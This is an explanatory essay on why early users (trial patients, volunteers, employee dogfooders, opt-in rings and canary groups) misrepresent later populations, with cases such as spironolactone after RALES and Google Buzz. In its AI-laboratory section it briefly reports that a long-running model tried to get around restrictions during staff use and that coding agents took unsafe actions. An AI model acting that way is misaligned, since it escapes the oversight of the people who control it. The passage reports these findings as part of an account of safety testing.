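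This selection may not show in the records. In a European trial of the same neck artery operation, surgeons or anaesthetists judged 62 of the patients assigned to surgery too frail to have it. Their average age was 64, and their age, blood pressure and medical histories were similar to those of the other patients. Within five years 52% of them had suffered a stroke or died, compared with 27% of the patients assigned to drug treatment alone. The doctors had noticed something important that nobody had recorded, so an analyst who tried to correct for the missing patients by matching age and diagnosis would have failed.

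Early trials of a new treatment may also overstate its risks because, as Rothwell notes, they often enrol very ill patients. Trials can avoid highly selective recruitment. GISSI-1, an Italian trial of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks, recruited 90% of the patients who arrived within 12 hours with a clear diagnosis and no medical reason against the treatment. It was one of very few such trials in which the death rate among untreated patients came close to the rate in ordinary hospitals.

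### The healthy volunteer effect

People who volunteer for research tend to be more health-conscious than people who don't, a pattern known as the healthy volunteer effect. Despite its name, the effect appears even in studies that accept sick people, so it does not depend on medical screening.

UK Biobank, a British health study, is the best-known example. Its organisers wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 503,317 of them, or 5.5%, joined. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues compared them with the general population in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (2017). At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower among the men in the study and 56% lower among the women. Cancer was 12% less common among the men and 18% less common among the women. Participants also smoked less and were less often obese. People in the least deprived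 areas were more than twice as likely to join as people in the most deprived areas. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* found that participants were about 3.5 years older on average than the people eligible to join, yet only 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of those eligible.

Biobank wasn't testing a treatment on its participants, so the gap in death rates mostly reflects who chose to join. Some illnesses that change how people respond to drugs were especially underrepresented. Among women aged 55 to 64, 0.2% of Biobank participants reported chronic kidney disease, compared with 1.9% in a national survey. A developer who recruited an early cohort the same way might get a tenth of the expected number of kidney patients, even with no rule excluding them.

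Fry and colleagues argue that the study can still give valid answers about the causes of disease. As with trials, this depends on a cause working in much the same way in everyone. The healthy volunteer effect is not universal, though. *Comparison of Demographic and Clinical Characteristics of Taiwan Biobank Participants With Nonparticipants* found a higher death rate among participants in a similar study than in a matched population.

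### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

Spironolactone is a cheap, old drug that blocks the hormone aldosterone. Aldosterone helps the kidneys remove potassium, so blocking it can cause hyperkalaemia, a dangerously high level of potassium in the blood that can stop the heart. ACE inhibitors, which most people with heart failure take, also raise potassium.

In 1999 the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) reported that spironolactone cut deaths by 30% among patients with severe heart failure. High potassium (hyperkalaemia) seemed to be a minor problem. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, severe cases occurred in 14 patients on the drug (2%) and 10 on placebo (1%), a difference that chance could explain. But the trial had excluded people with poor kidney function (creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL) and people whose potassium was already above 5.0. Its patients were also younger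 and more often male than ordinary patients with heart failure. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* gives their average age as 65 and the share of women as 27%, compared with 78 and 50% in an observational study of ordinary patients.

Doctors adopted spironolactone quickly, and its use in heart failure in the United States rose more than sevenfold (Giordano 2006, *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure*). *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites an American study in which 31% of the patients had kidney function or potassium levels that would have kept them out of RALES. In research described by HCPLive (2006), a medical news site, only two-thirds of patients had their potassium and creatinine tested.

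Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked the prescriptions and hospital records of more than 1.3 million people in Ontario aged 66 or over. They focused on those who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital with heart failure. The rates per 1,000 such patients were as follows.

| | 1994 | 2001 |
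|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Prescriptions jumped immediately after the trial's publication. Juurlink and colleagues estimated that in 2001 these patients had 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia and 73 more deaths in hospital than earlier trends would have predicted, though the range for the deaths was wide, from 27 to 120. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, so the benefit seen in RALES did not show up in Ontario's figures.

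*Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, a 2010 study by Wei, Struthers and colleagues, found no such rise in records from Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people. By late 2001, 70% of a similar group of heart failure patients there were taking spironolactone, compared with about 15% in Ontario. Yet there were only two admissions for hyperkalaemia in the last quarter of 2001 and three in 2007. Potassium tests had doubled between early 1999 and late 2001, and Wei and colleagues think this careful monitoring probably prevented serious cases. Mild hyperkalaemia became more common but severe hyperkalaemia did not, as one would expect if doctors were catching the problem early.

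Tayside's small population probably doesn't explain the difference. If about one resident in six was over 65, an increase on Ontario's scale would have meant nearly 30 extra admissions a year, and the counts were far below that. But Wei and colleagues included younger patients, studied a single region and did not adjust for other risk factors, so they could not prove that the blood tests caused the difference.

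In the Tayside records, 76% of the heart failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia on spironolactone had previously had a creatinine level above 220 micromoles per litre. That is almost exactly the RALES limit in different units, so these patients had a record of kidney function poor enough to keep them out of the trial. Most patients who developed hyperkalaemia later stopped taking the drug.

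*Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* attributes much of the harm to doctors using spironolactone badly. That may be a fair defence of the drug, but it doesn't make RALES a better forecast, because the patients who took the drug in practice included some whose doctors ignored the eligibility criteria or skipped the blood tests. Both the choice of patients and the way the drug was used seem to have contributed. A trial of the same size in older patients with weaker kidneys and ordinary monitoring would probably have shown more hyperkalaemia.

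### Evidence that selection often matters little

Spironolactone is memorable partly because it went wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often selection causes trouble. Vist, Bryant and colleagues (2008) studied the question more systematically in *Outcomes of patients who participate in randomized controlled trials*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They compared 86,640 patients treated inside trials with 57,205 treated outside them. Of the 98 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, such as death, 85 showed no statistically significant difference. Trial patients did better in eight and worse in five. Vist and colleagues concluded that these findings challenge the claim that trial results don't apply to usual practice.

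The review suggests that the extra attention trial patients get doesn't make a large difference to their health. If it did, they should have done better than the outsiders far more often. But according to Cochrane's summary, the outsiders had been eligible for the trial and received similar treatment. The review was designed to compare similar patients, so it can't show what happens to patients excluded by the eligibility criteria. A lack of statistical significance can also mean that a study was too small to detect a difference.

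In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a computer tool called Trial Pathfinder to test how eligibility criteria affect a trial's results. They ran it on the records of 61,094 Americans with advanced lung cancer. The tool imitates a completed trial by finding patients who received either of the treatments the trial compared. It then applies different combinations of the trial's eligibility criteria and recalculates the hazard ratio for each, which compares the death rates under the two treatments. A ratio of 0.7 means that patients on the new drug die at 70% of the rate of the others.

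*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original trial criteria. Some common rules, such as limits on laboratory results, barely affected the hazard ratio. When Liu and colleagues relaxed these rules, the pool of eligible patients doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05, so the drugs looked slightly more effective. Many of the excluded patients might have benefited from joining the trials.

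This is strong evidence against excluding lung cancer patients out of habit. It is less useful for judging side effects, because the hazard ratio measured survival. The records also include only those excluded patients whose doctors chose to treat them, and the doctors may have avoided treating the frailest.

### Which patients fare worse than trials suggest

Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, also used American medical records to imitate trials, in this case 11 major trials of treatments for lung, breast, prostate and bowel cancer. Their method, TrialTranslator, uses a machine-learning model and information such as age, weight loss, blood tests and ability to carry out daily activities to predict each patient's risk of dying. The researchers then split the patients in each imitation trial into three equal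 groups by predicted risk. Within each group, they compared the new treatment with the old one, after weighting the patients to make the two sides as similar as possible.

In about half of the comparisons, low-risk and medium-risk patients lived about as long on the new treatments as the original trials had reported. In the high-risk group, typical survival was 62% shorter on average than in the original trials, and it fell below the trials' margin of error in all 11. High-risk patients also benefited less from treatment. In seven of the 11 trials, the new treatment gave them no more than three extra months, the usual threshold for a worthwhile gain.

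KEYNOTE-189, a trial of an immune-boosting drug for lung cancer, had some of the most striking results. The table gives median survival in months.

| Patients | New treatment | Old treatment | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 22.0 | 10.6 | 11 |
| Low-risk third | 23.9 | 19.8 | 4 |
| Medium-risk third | 12.4 | 11.0 | 1 |
| High-risk third | 5.1 | 4.7 | less than 1 |

Stricter eligibility rules made little difference to the estimated survival gain. When Orcutt and colleagues counted only patients who met the original trials' full criteria, the gain in median survival stayed within three months of the earlier estimate in 31 of 33 comparisons. This fits the finding that common criteria hardly affect the average result. About 60% of high-risk patients met the full criteria, so a patient can satisfy every written rule and still be much sicker than the people who took part.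 This suggests that much of the selection happens elsewhere, perhaps when doctors decide whom to invite.

Liu and colleagues found that the excluded patients benefited, while Orcutt and colleagues found that the sickest gained little. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.7 for everyone and death rates stay constant over time. A patient who would typically have lived 20 months without it gains about 8.6 months, while one who would have lived five months gains about 2.1. The relative reduction in risk is the same for both, but the sicker patient gains only a quarter as much time and may suffer just as much from side effects.

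The size of the gap between these patients and the original trials is uncertain. Even when Orcutt and colleagues used the strict criteria and didn't divide patients by risk, only five of the 11 imitations closely matched the original result, and the treatments looked less effective on average. Patients on the old treatment could switch to the new one later, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. Doctors may also have chosen treatments for reasons that weren't recorded. The pattern across risk groups also has exceptions. In one prostate cancer trial, high-risk patients gained almost 12 months and low-risk patients gained nothing. Still, high-risk patients survived only a short time in all four cancers, and a doctor who quotes the trial's figure to a frail patient will usually be far too optimistic.

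Researchers have also used medical records to study spironolactone in people with kidney disease, whom RALES largely excluded. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* found 55 hospital admissions with hyperkalaemia per 1,000 users a year, compared with 19 per 1,000 non-users. A later study, *Effect of spironolactone on cardiovascular and renal outcomes*, found a smaller difference, with a 44% higher risk of severe hyperkalaemia among users. They were also 23% more likely to die during the study but 21% less likely to have a stroke.

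The extra deaths are hard to interpret, because doctors tend to give spironolactone to sicker patients. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce RALES from medical records. Patients taking the drug seemed to die more often than closely matched patients who weren't, the opposite of what the randomised trial had found. The extra hyperkalaemia is more believable, since trials of this class of drugs found it too. An analysis cited by *Hyperkalemia* pooled trials with more than 16,000 heart patients in total and found high potassium in 9.3% of those on the drugs and 4.3% of those on placebo.

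## Employees and invited testers as first users

Hiring and daily work make employees who try out their company's software as unusual as the healthy volunteers a clinic screens, even though nobody screens the employees.

Employees know what the product should do and which parts are unreliable. An engineer at the thermostat company has had "adaptive mode" explained to her, while a customer has to guess what it does. If the schedule screen freezes whenever two people edit it at once, she and her colleagues soon stop doing that, and after a month the fault no longer bothers anyone in the office. When something goes wrong at her home, she can ask the person who wrote the code, whereas a customer might spend a cold weekend waiting for the support line to open.

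Staff are also alike, doing similar work on similar equipment, often in one language. And they have reasons to keep some complaints to themselves. A junior employee who finds a feature creepy has to tell the colleagues who spent a year on it, perhaps including her manager. Reporting a crash is much easier because nobody will dismiss it as a matter of taste.

### What dogfooding finds

Dogfooding works well for finding crashes, broken features and slow screens, which tend to affect both employees and customers. Employees can also give precise reports, because they can send the error log, repeat the steps while a developer watches and answer questions a week later. Outside users are more likely to report only that the app "stopped working" and not reply to follow-up emails.

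Employees are worse at judging what a feature will do to other people's lives. Dana Chisnell, a usability researcher, told MIT Technology Review in 2010 that user testing concentrates on whether people can complete mechanical tasks, such as adding a friend, and pays less attention to what happens afterwards. Google's advice now reflects this weakness. In O'Reilly's *Starting Your Own Dogfooding and Adversarial Testing Programs*, a Google team recommends dogfooding but also tells developers to seek out people historically under-represented among testers, by age, race, ethnicity and ability.

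### Google Buzz

Chisnell was talking about Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail on 9 February 2010. About 20,000 employees had tested it. Google also had a Trusted Tester programme, which gave new products to employees' friends and relatives before launch. *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt*, by Kobie, describes a BBC interview in which product manager Todd Jackson admitted that the Buzz team had skipped this programme. Buzz therefore went straight from Google's staff to Gmail users. Two days after the launch, Jackson (2010) wrote in *Millions of Buzz users, and improvements based on your feedback* that tens of millions of people had tried it.

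A new social network is dull until its users have people to follow, and Google wanted to spare them the work of building a list. The harm came from two defaults:

1. Buzz automatically set each user up to follow the people they emailed and chatted with most.
2. It then showed that list on the user's public profile.

Anyone who looked at a user's profile could work out whom that user wrote to most often. The Los Angeles Times article *Google Buzz settlement would give Google new privacy rules* (2011) gives a mistress, a lawyer and a headhunter as examples of contacts someone might want to keep secret. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Google enrolled some people in parts of Buzz even after they declined by clicking "Nah, go to my inbox", and that the option to turn Buzz off did not fully remove users.

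One person affected blogged under the pseudonym Harriet Jacobs about surviving rape and abuse by her husband. Duncan, in Digital Trends, quotes her as saying her abusive ex-husband was her third most frequent contact. According to MIT Technology Review, Buzz automatically made him one of her followers, along with his friends and strangers who wrote to her blog. Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010) quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov's warning that the Iranian or Chinese government could use Buzz to find out who activists knew. Google received thousands of complaints. The FTC lists patients, students, employers and competitors among the contacts people were upset to see published.

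Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that month that Buzz had disclosed nobody's personal information. That is hard to reconcile with the complaints, or with how quickly Google changed the product. On 11 February, Google made the option to hide the lists easier to find. On 13 February, *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback* (Jackson, 2010) announced that Buzz would now suggest people to follow and wait for the user to approve them. Google also disconnected users' photo albums and shared reading lists from Buzz, and added a Gmail setting to hide or disable it, as ITPro's *Google forced into second Buzz backtrack* reports. Existing users could wait weeks for a chance to revisit their choices. In April, *Confirm your Buzz settings* (Jackson, 2010) asked users to check their settings.

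Changing the defaults protected later users, but an ex-husband who had already seen a name would still know it. When a fault crashes an app, the company can restore the old version and most of the harm stops. It cannot undo the leak of a contact list, so fixing that kind of fault quickly after launch is a poor substitute for finding it beforehand.

In March 2011 Google agreed to settle the FTC's charges without admitting to breaking the law. The settlement required a comprehensive privacy programme, the first the FTC had imposed through a settlement, and an independent audit every two years for 20 years. Google also had to get users' consent before sharing their information in ways that went against its earlier promises. In a separate class action, it set aside $8.5 million for groups that teach people about privacy, according to Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz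 social media integration*.

### Would friends and family have caught it?

The Trusted Testers might well have helped prevent this, because friends and relatives use Gmail for their private lives, and a public list of someone's doctor, landlord and former husband looks alarming. If employees tried Buzz mainly through their work accounts, their lists would have consisted largely of colleagues, whose names were no secret in the office. PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010), by the privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein, suggests another cause. People inside Google shared information so freely that they may have forgotten that outsiders keep the different parts of their lives separate. Weinstein had no inside knowledge and calls this speculation.

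But the problem was hardly a lack of testers. Suppose one person in 500 has a dangerous or secret relationship with someone they email often. Google's 20,000 employees would have included about 40 of them, while 1,000 friends and relatives would have included two. Google would have needed at least one of those two to notice the list, realize that strangers could read it, and complain.

A closed test would also have hidden much of the harm. An ex-husband outside the test couldn't follow anyone, and a list visible only to other testers would reveal little. The danger grew with the number of people on Buzz, so a tester would have had to anticipate it without experiencing it.

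Andrew McLaughlin's experience is another reason for doubt. He was Google's former head of global public policy and was working on internet policy at the White House. Laboratorium's *More Proof That Google Buzz Is Unusably Dangerous to Your Privacy* (2010) describes how Buzz exposed his contacts. eWEEK's *Ex-Googler Falls Prey to Wonderful Privacy Flaw of Google Buzz* reports that they included almost 30 Google employees, among them lobbyists and lawyers. A campaign group then demanded his emails with the company. If someone with his background could end up with a public contact list, an engineer's cousin could easily have overlooked that hers was public.

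Weinstein, by contrast, knew what to look for, and when he tried the product on launch day he noticed the risk that 20,000 testers had missed. Google already employed people to work full time on privacy and free expression, but *Google Buzzkill* infers that the Buzz team never consulted them. Asking them, or interviewing a few people with a reason to hide their contacts, would probably have been cheaper and more reliable than adding another thousand testers.

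Even a clear warning might not have stopped the launch. Joseph Bonneau, a Cambridge researcher who had studied the privacy settings of social networks, told MIT Technology Review that people would not have wanted to use Buzz if Google had surrounded it with privacy warnings. Yahoo had launched a similar opt-in network, and most people ignored it. A team that needed a full network on the first day had a reason to dismiss complaints about the defaults. Google denied reasoning this way. In an interview for *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* (Boulton, 2010), Bradley Horowitz, the executive in charge, said the company had not foreseen the reaction.

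### Staff use at AI laboratories

AI developers treat use by their own staff as a formal stage of release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides work on a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to a news summary in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

During research, OpenAI runs a model in an isolated environment. In internal deployment, the model leaves that environment and employees use it for real work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. OpenAI uses what it learns to help decide whether to release the model. Internal deployment also gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and computing systems, which OpenAI regards as a large increase in risk. The company therefore tests the model's behaviour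 before internal deployment, partly by replaying records of employees' coding sessions. It monitors all staff use of its most advanced models. Employees who use Codex, its coding agent, must normally also turn on a check that refers risky-looking actions back to them.

Employees are a better early cohort than the public for detecting some harms, such as an AI agent ignoring its instructions while working alone on a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods without supervision. Limited staff use revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, including attempts to get around restrictions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added safeguards and then restored access for a limited group of staff. A random sample of ChatGPT users might never have found these problems,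 because few would have given a model a difficult research task and left it running for days.

Staff use can reveal a fault but understate the damage it will do elsewhere. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI, whose team built ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code. The problems included sloppy code and unsafe actions by the agents. Yang's team had several layers of tests, ran the agents in isolated environments, and had engineers review the results. A shopkeeper who asks the same agent for a booking system may have none of these safeguards, and may be unable to tell that the code is bad until customers' details leak.

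A model used only inside a company can still affect people outside it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that developers would use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else had them, and called this a key source of both benefits and risks. Once a model can reach the internet, it can harm people who have never heard of it. They are part of the exposed population from the first day of staff use, but nobody has asked them to report problems.

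The largest gap is in ordinary personal use. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Those users include schoolchildren, people with psychosis, and people who ask about chest pains in a language that few of the developers speak. If one user in 2,000 talked to a chatbot about their troubles for hours every day, that would be 600,000 people. A company of 5,000 would have two or three such people, but they are unlikely to do this on a work account that their employer monitors, so the staff test would probably miss this use entirely.

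Employees also rarely try to misuse the model. OpenAI acknowledges that general release adds users who want to cause harm, as well as many new tasks and settings. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. Manipulation happens through conversation, so staff who mainly write code with a model will see little of it.

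### Invited experts and vetted customers

Developers fill some of these gaps by inviting outsiders. A red team attacks a product to find its weaknesses, and its members are usually chosen because they understand a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which help outsiders judge whether the assessors are independent. Outsiders can also get a fair idea of the organisations' technical expertise from their names, but they can't tell which languages the individual assessors speak or whether any of them has ever relied on a chatbot during a crisis.

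A red team can be useful even if it doesn't resemble the public. If a single biologist gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the developer knows the model can do it, however unusual the biologist is. Finding no problems is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The rule of three does not apply, because red teamers choose their attacks deliberately, so their attempts are not a random sample of future use. Even if fifty attacks by English-speaking security experts fail, a teenager writing in Hindi might still get a harmful answer by accident. Testers' warnings help only if the developer acts on them. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

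Some releases go only to approved customers. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted specialists through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. 日本時事新聞 describes them as part of OpenAI's defences against attackers. Vetting is a sensible way to limit misuse, and the specialists can find out whether the tools work in real laboratories and security teams. But because vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to misuse the tools, a low rate of misuse among approved customers would be a very poor predictor of the rate after general release.

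### Who judges whether an answer is safe

Developers also pay people to read a model's conversations and rate them as safe or unsafe. The result can depend on whom they ask. Suppose 100 people rate a joke about an arranged marriage. Eighty come from a group in which 10% find it harmful, and 20 from a group in which 60% do. Then 8 + 12 = 20 people vote "harmful", so a developer who goes by the majority records the joke as safe. If the group sizes were swapped, 50 of the 100 would vote "harmful" and the vote would be tied.

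*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of chatbot conversations that preserves such disagreements. Many people rated the safety of each conversation, and the dataset records their gender, age and racial or ethnic group alongside their ratings. Analysts can see how opinions divide, which a single "safe" or "unsafe" label would hide, and try different ways of combining the ratings. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) adds that the creators balanced the raters' demographics and treated differences of opinion as diversity rather than as bias to remove.

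A demographically balanced panel can still miss a harm. Raters judge a finished conversation they took no part in, and a chat that seems kind to them may do damage when someone has one like it every night for months. Age, gender and ethnicity are also only rough indicators of who is vulnerable. A panel with many young women may include nobody who has had an eating disorder, and its members could all approve diet advice that would be dangerous to someone who has.

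## Opt-in users, regional pilots and canary groups

Employees, invited experts and paid raters rarely number more than a few thousand. A developer can reach more people before general release by asking customers to volunteer, picking a region or type of customer, or choosing users at random.

If the thermostat company asks for volunteers, it will get customers who like new gadgets and keep their apps up to date. *Safe Velocity* lists the people such programmes attract as early adopters, bloggers, system administrators and software developers. They have agreed to take a risk, and they write more precise reports than most customers would. But a customer who hasn't opened the app since installation is very unlikely to volunteer.

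The company could instead install the software in every home in one city, so that the pilot includes people with no interest in thermostats. This could also reveal faults that appear only when neighbours all have the same software. If every house in a street starts heating at 6 a.m., the local power supply may fail, which would never happen with 20,000 homes scattered across a country. However, a pilot in a mild coastal city provides no information about mountain winters. A cold snap during the pilot would also affect every home in it, so the company needs a similar city without the software for comparison. Choosing one type of customer similarly limits what a pilot can show. Microsoft runs an invitation-only programme in which large companies try Windows updates early, and those companies have IT departments to deal with problems that a household would face alone.

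Random assignment gives the most representative sample, but it gives the new version to people who never agreed to test it and may not report problems. *Safe Velocity* calls such experiments inherently riskier, which is a good reason to try a new version on volunteers first.

### Microsoft's rings

*Safe Velocity* recommends four rings for products such as Microsoft Office. Engineers run an A/B test in each ring and move to the next when the new version meets that ring's pass criterion. Success metrics measure what the company hopes to improve in the long run, such as how many users come back.

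| Ring | Users | Duration | Smallest detectable change | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and employees who volunteer) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | About 10% | People use the feature, and no bug worsens a guardrail metric by more than about 10% |
| Internal (employees who use the product regularly) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% | Same limit on guardrail metrics, and no fall in use of the product |
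| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | About 3% for guardrail metrics, 1% for success metrics | The feature's own metrics improve and no others get worse |
| Production (the general public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | 0.5% or less | Success metrics or the feature's own metrics improve, sometimes at the expense of others |

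Size explains much of the difference in what each ring can find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, an A/B test needs roughly

n = 16 × σ² / (Δ × μ)²

users in each of its two groups. Here μ is the metric's average, σ is its standard deviation, and Δ is the change as a fraction of the average. If σ is half of μ, a 10% change takes 400 users in each group, a 3% change about 4,400, a 1% change 40,000 and a 0.5% change 160,000. Waiting longer is a poor substitute for a bigger ring, because mostly the same people come back. For one Office crash metric, a week in the dogfood ring was enough to detect a 10% change. A second week added only about 20% more users and improved the figure to about 8%.

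The rings also differ in what their users do. The Insiders are more varied than the employees, so they trigger bugs that the employees didn't encounter. Some problems take time to measure; for example, a metric that counts people who return after seven days needs a test of about two weeks. Engineers also fix the faults they find in one ring before releasing to the next, so the remaining faults tend to be subtler.

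*Safe Velocity* checked this against hundreds of Office rollouts in 2018. In the two employee rings, 35% of rollouts moved a guardrail metric significantly, 79% of them within three days. Most of the changes were between 10% and 50%. Among Insiders and the general public, about 30% of rollouts still moved a guardrail metric, but mostly by less than 10%, a change that would have been hard to detect in the employee rings. These figures include improvements, so they don't show how many faults each ring revealed.

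As with the fasting app, an average can hide harm to a few people. Suppose a new version crashes five times as often for 1% of users and no more often for anyone else. The average crash rate rises by 4%, well within the 10% limit for the employee rings. The Insiders ring could detect the problem only if about 1% of Insiders are affected too.

### The mobile view in Word

Volunteers' comments can mislead even when the ring includes the people who dislike a change. In the first half of 2017, the Word for Android team tested a new default view on Insiders. Documents had previously opened in a print layout. The new mobile view zoomed in and gave the document more of the screen, which made editing easier. Most of the Insiders who commented said they really liked it.

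*Safe Velocity* describes a more mixed result from the A/B test. Engagement rose among the people who created or edited at least one document, about 30% of users, but fell among the other 70%, who only opened and read documents. People with the new default were also 13% more likely to switch to the other view within five seconds of opening a document. Yet one of the main success metrics was about 2.5% higher overall, so a team that looked only at that average might well have released the change. The Word team instead redesigned it so that Word would open a document in the mobile view only if the user had last closed it in that view.

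The average effect might even have reversed among the general public. Suppose the new view raises engagement by 15% among editors and lowers it by 3% among readers, with both groups starting at the same level. If 30% of users are editors, average engagement rises by 2.4%. If only 15% of the public edit documents on their phones, the public's average engagement falls by 0.3%.

People also comment only on what they notice. In 2013 Microsoft changed the font colours on Bing's search results so slightly that almost nobody could see the difference without comparing the versions side by side. The change still brought in about $10 million a year. A harmful change could be just as hard to notice.

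### Frequent users in a randomised test

A randomised test includes only the people who visit while it is running, and frequent users are more likely to visit. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half of them visit every day, and the others have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users would make up about two-thirds of the test but only half of the site's users. Random assignment does not correct this imbalance, because it applies only to people who visit during the test.

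Someone who visits on any given day with probability p has this chance of appearing at least once in k days:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The test includes 50% of the light users after one day, 75% after two and 99% after a week, so the bias in this example soon disappears. Real products also have users who visit once a month or once a year. A 14-day test would include about 38% of people who visit one day in 30, and 4% of people who visit one day in 365.

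Because of these very light users, the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so doubling a test's length roughly halves the bias. A test of k days mainly misses people who visit less than about once in k days. If users are spread fairly evenly over the lowest visiting rates, doubling k halves the size of that group. For instance, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the test misses a share of users equal to the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1), or 1 in 15 after 14 days and 1 in 29 after 28 days.

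Wang and colleagues studied a metric that divides the total effect by the number of users and days. People who never appear add nothing to the total, but they should still be counted as users. Leaving them out makes the effect look too large. In a simulation with p spread evenly, the true effect was 1/3, and a 14-day test that leaves them out should give 1/3 × 15/14, or about 0.357.

They correct this with the jackknife, a method that compares the full result with results from slightly less data. Let a be the true effect and h(k) the estimate from k days. If the bias is b/k for some constant b, then

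h(k) = a + b/k

Multiplying the k-day estimate by k gives ka + b, and multiplying the estimate from one day fewer by k − 1 gives (k − 1)a + b. Subtracting the second from the first removes b:

a = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

In the simulation, h(14) is about 0.3571 and h(13) about 0.3590, so the corrected estimate is 5.000 − 4.667 = 0.333, which matches the true value. To reduce the effect of chance, the analyst leaves out each of the 14 days in turn and averages the results. Over 100 simulated experiments, the average error fell from 0.022 to −0.002. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on several real datasets, where it brought the results of short tests closer to those of long ones.

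The correction assumes that users don't affect one another and that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. Both assumptions can fail when a product does harm. An abusive message affects someone other than the sender, and people upset by an update may visit less.

With a different measure, heavy-user bias can make a harm look too small. Suppose a new checkout page makes one in ten of the website's light users pay twice but doesn't affect heavy users. If everyone got the new page, it would eventually harm 10 of the 200 users, or 5%. On the first day, it would harm about 5 of the 150 who visit, or 3.3%.

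### Novelty and short tests

A test can also end before people's behaviour has settled. People may use a feature more at first because it is new, which is called a novelty effect. Conversely, people who are used to the old version sometimes do badly with the new one until they adapt.

Wang and colleagues simulated a novelty effect by making a new feature's benefit 10% larger than normal on a user's first day, 5% larger on the second, and so on. This raised the average error of a 14-day test to 0.037. The jackknife reduced the error only to 0.013, because it corrects for users who didn't turn up and doesn't adjust for the novelty effect in users who took part.

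The novelty of a change can hide its harm. A news app that starts sending more alerts may gain visits for two weeks and then lose readers for months as they tire of the interruptions. A longer test would show this, but the longer a test runs, the more people change phones or clear their browser's cookies, and the company loses track of which version they had. Long tests also delay every later release. Google strongly advises testing one new version at a time, and a team that follows this advice and releases daily can't spend a week on each version.

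### How canary analysis works

Canary analysis is designed for short tests. Monitoring software compares the canary, which receives a share of live traffic, with the rest of the service over the same period. This is more reliable than comparing the new version with last week's figures, because traffic varies by hour and by day.

In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, it raises the whole service's error rate by only 1 percentage point, which can be hard to tell apart from ordinary errors. Measuring each version's error rate separately makes the problem obvious, and the system can then stop the release automatically.

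Google recommends using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. For a web service, the best are usually response codes, which record whether each request succeeded, and latency, the delay before a reply. Processor use is less helpful because it can rise without affecting anyone. Teams should look for crashes and failed requests in the first, small stage, and can add subtler metrics in later, larger stages.

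The canary must also receive a representative mix of traffic. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a test in the middle of the night would miss them. But representative traffic is different from a representative group of people. It weights each person by the number of requests they make, so someone who logs in once a month barely counts.

Server errors are easy to catch because the server records each one immediately, along with the version that caused it. Harm to people rarely leaves such a record. When the thermostat software lets an 85-year-old's bedroom cool to 14 degrees, the server still logs every request as a success. The customer may fall ill days later, and the hospital won't inform the thermostat company. If the service assigns each request to a version separately, a person may get both versions in one afternoon, which would make even a known injury hard to trace to one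 of them.

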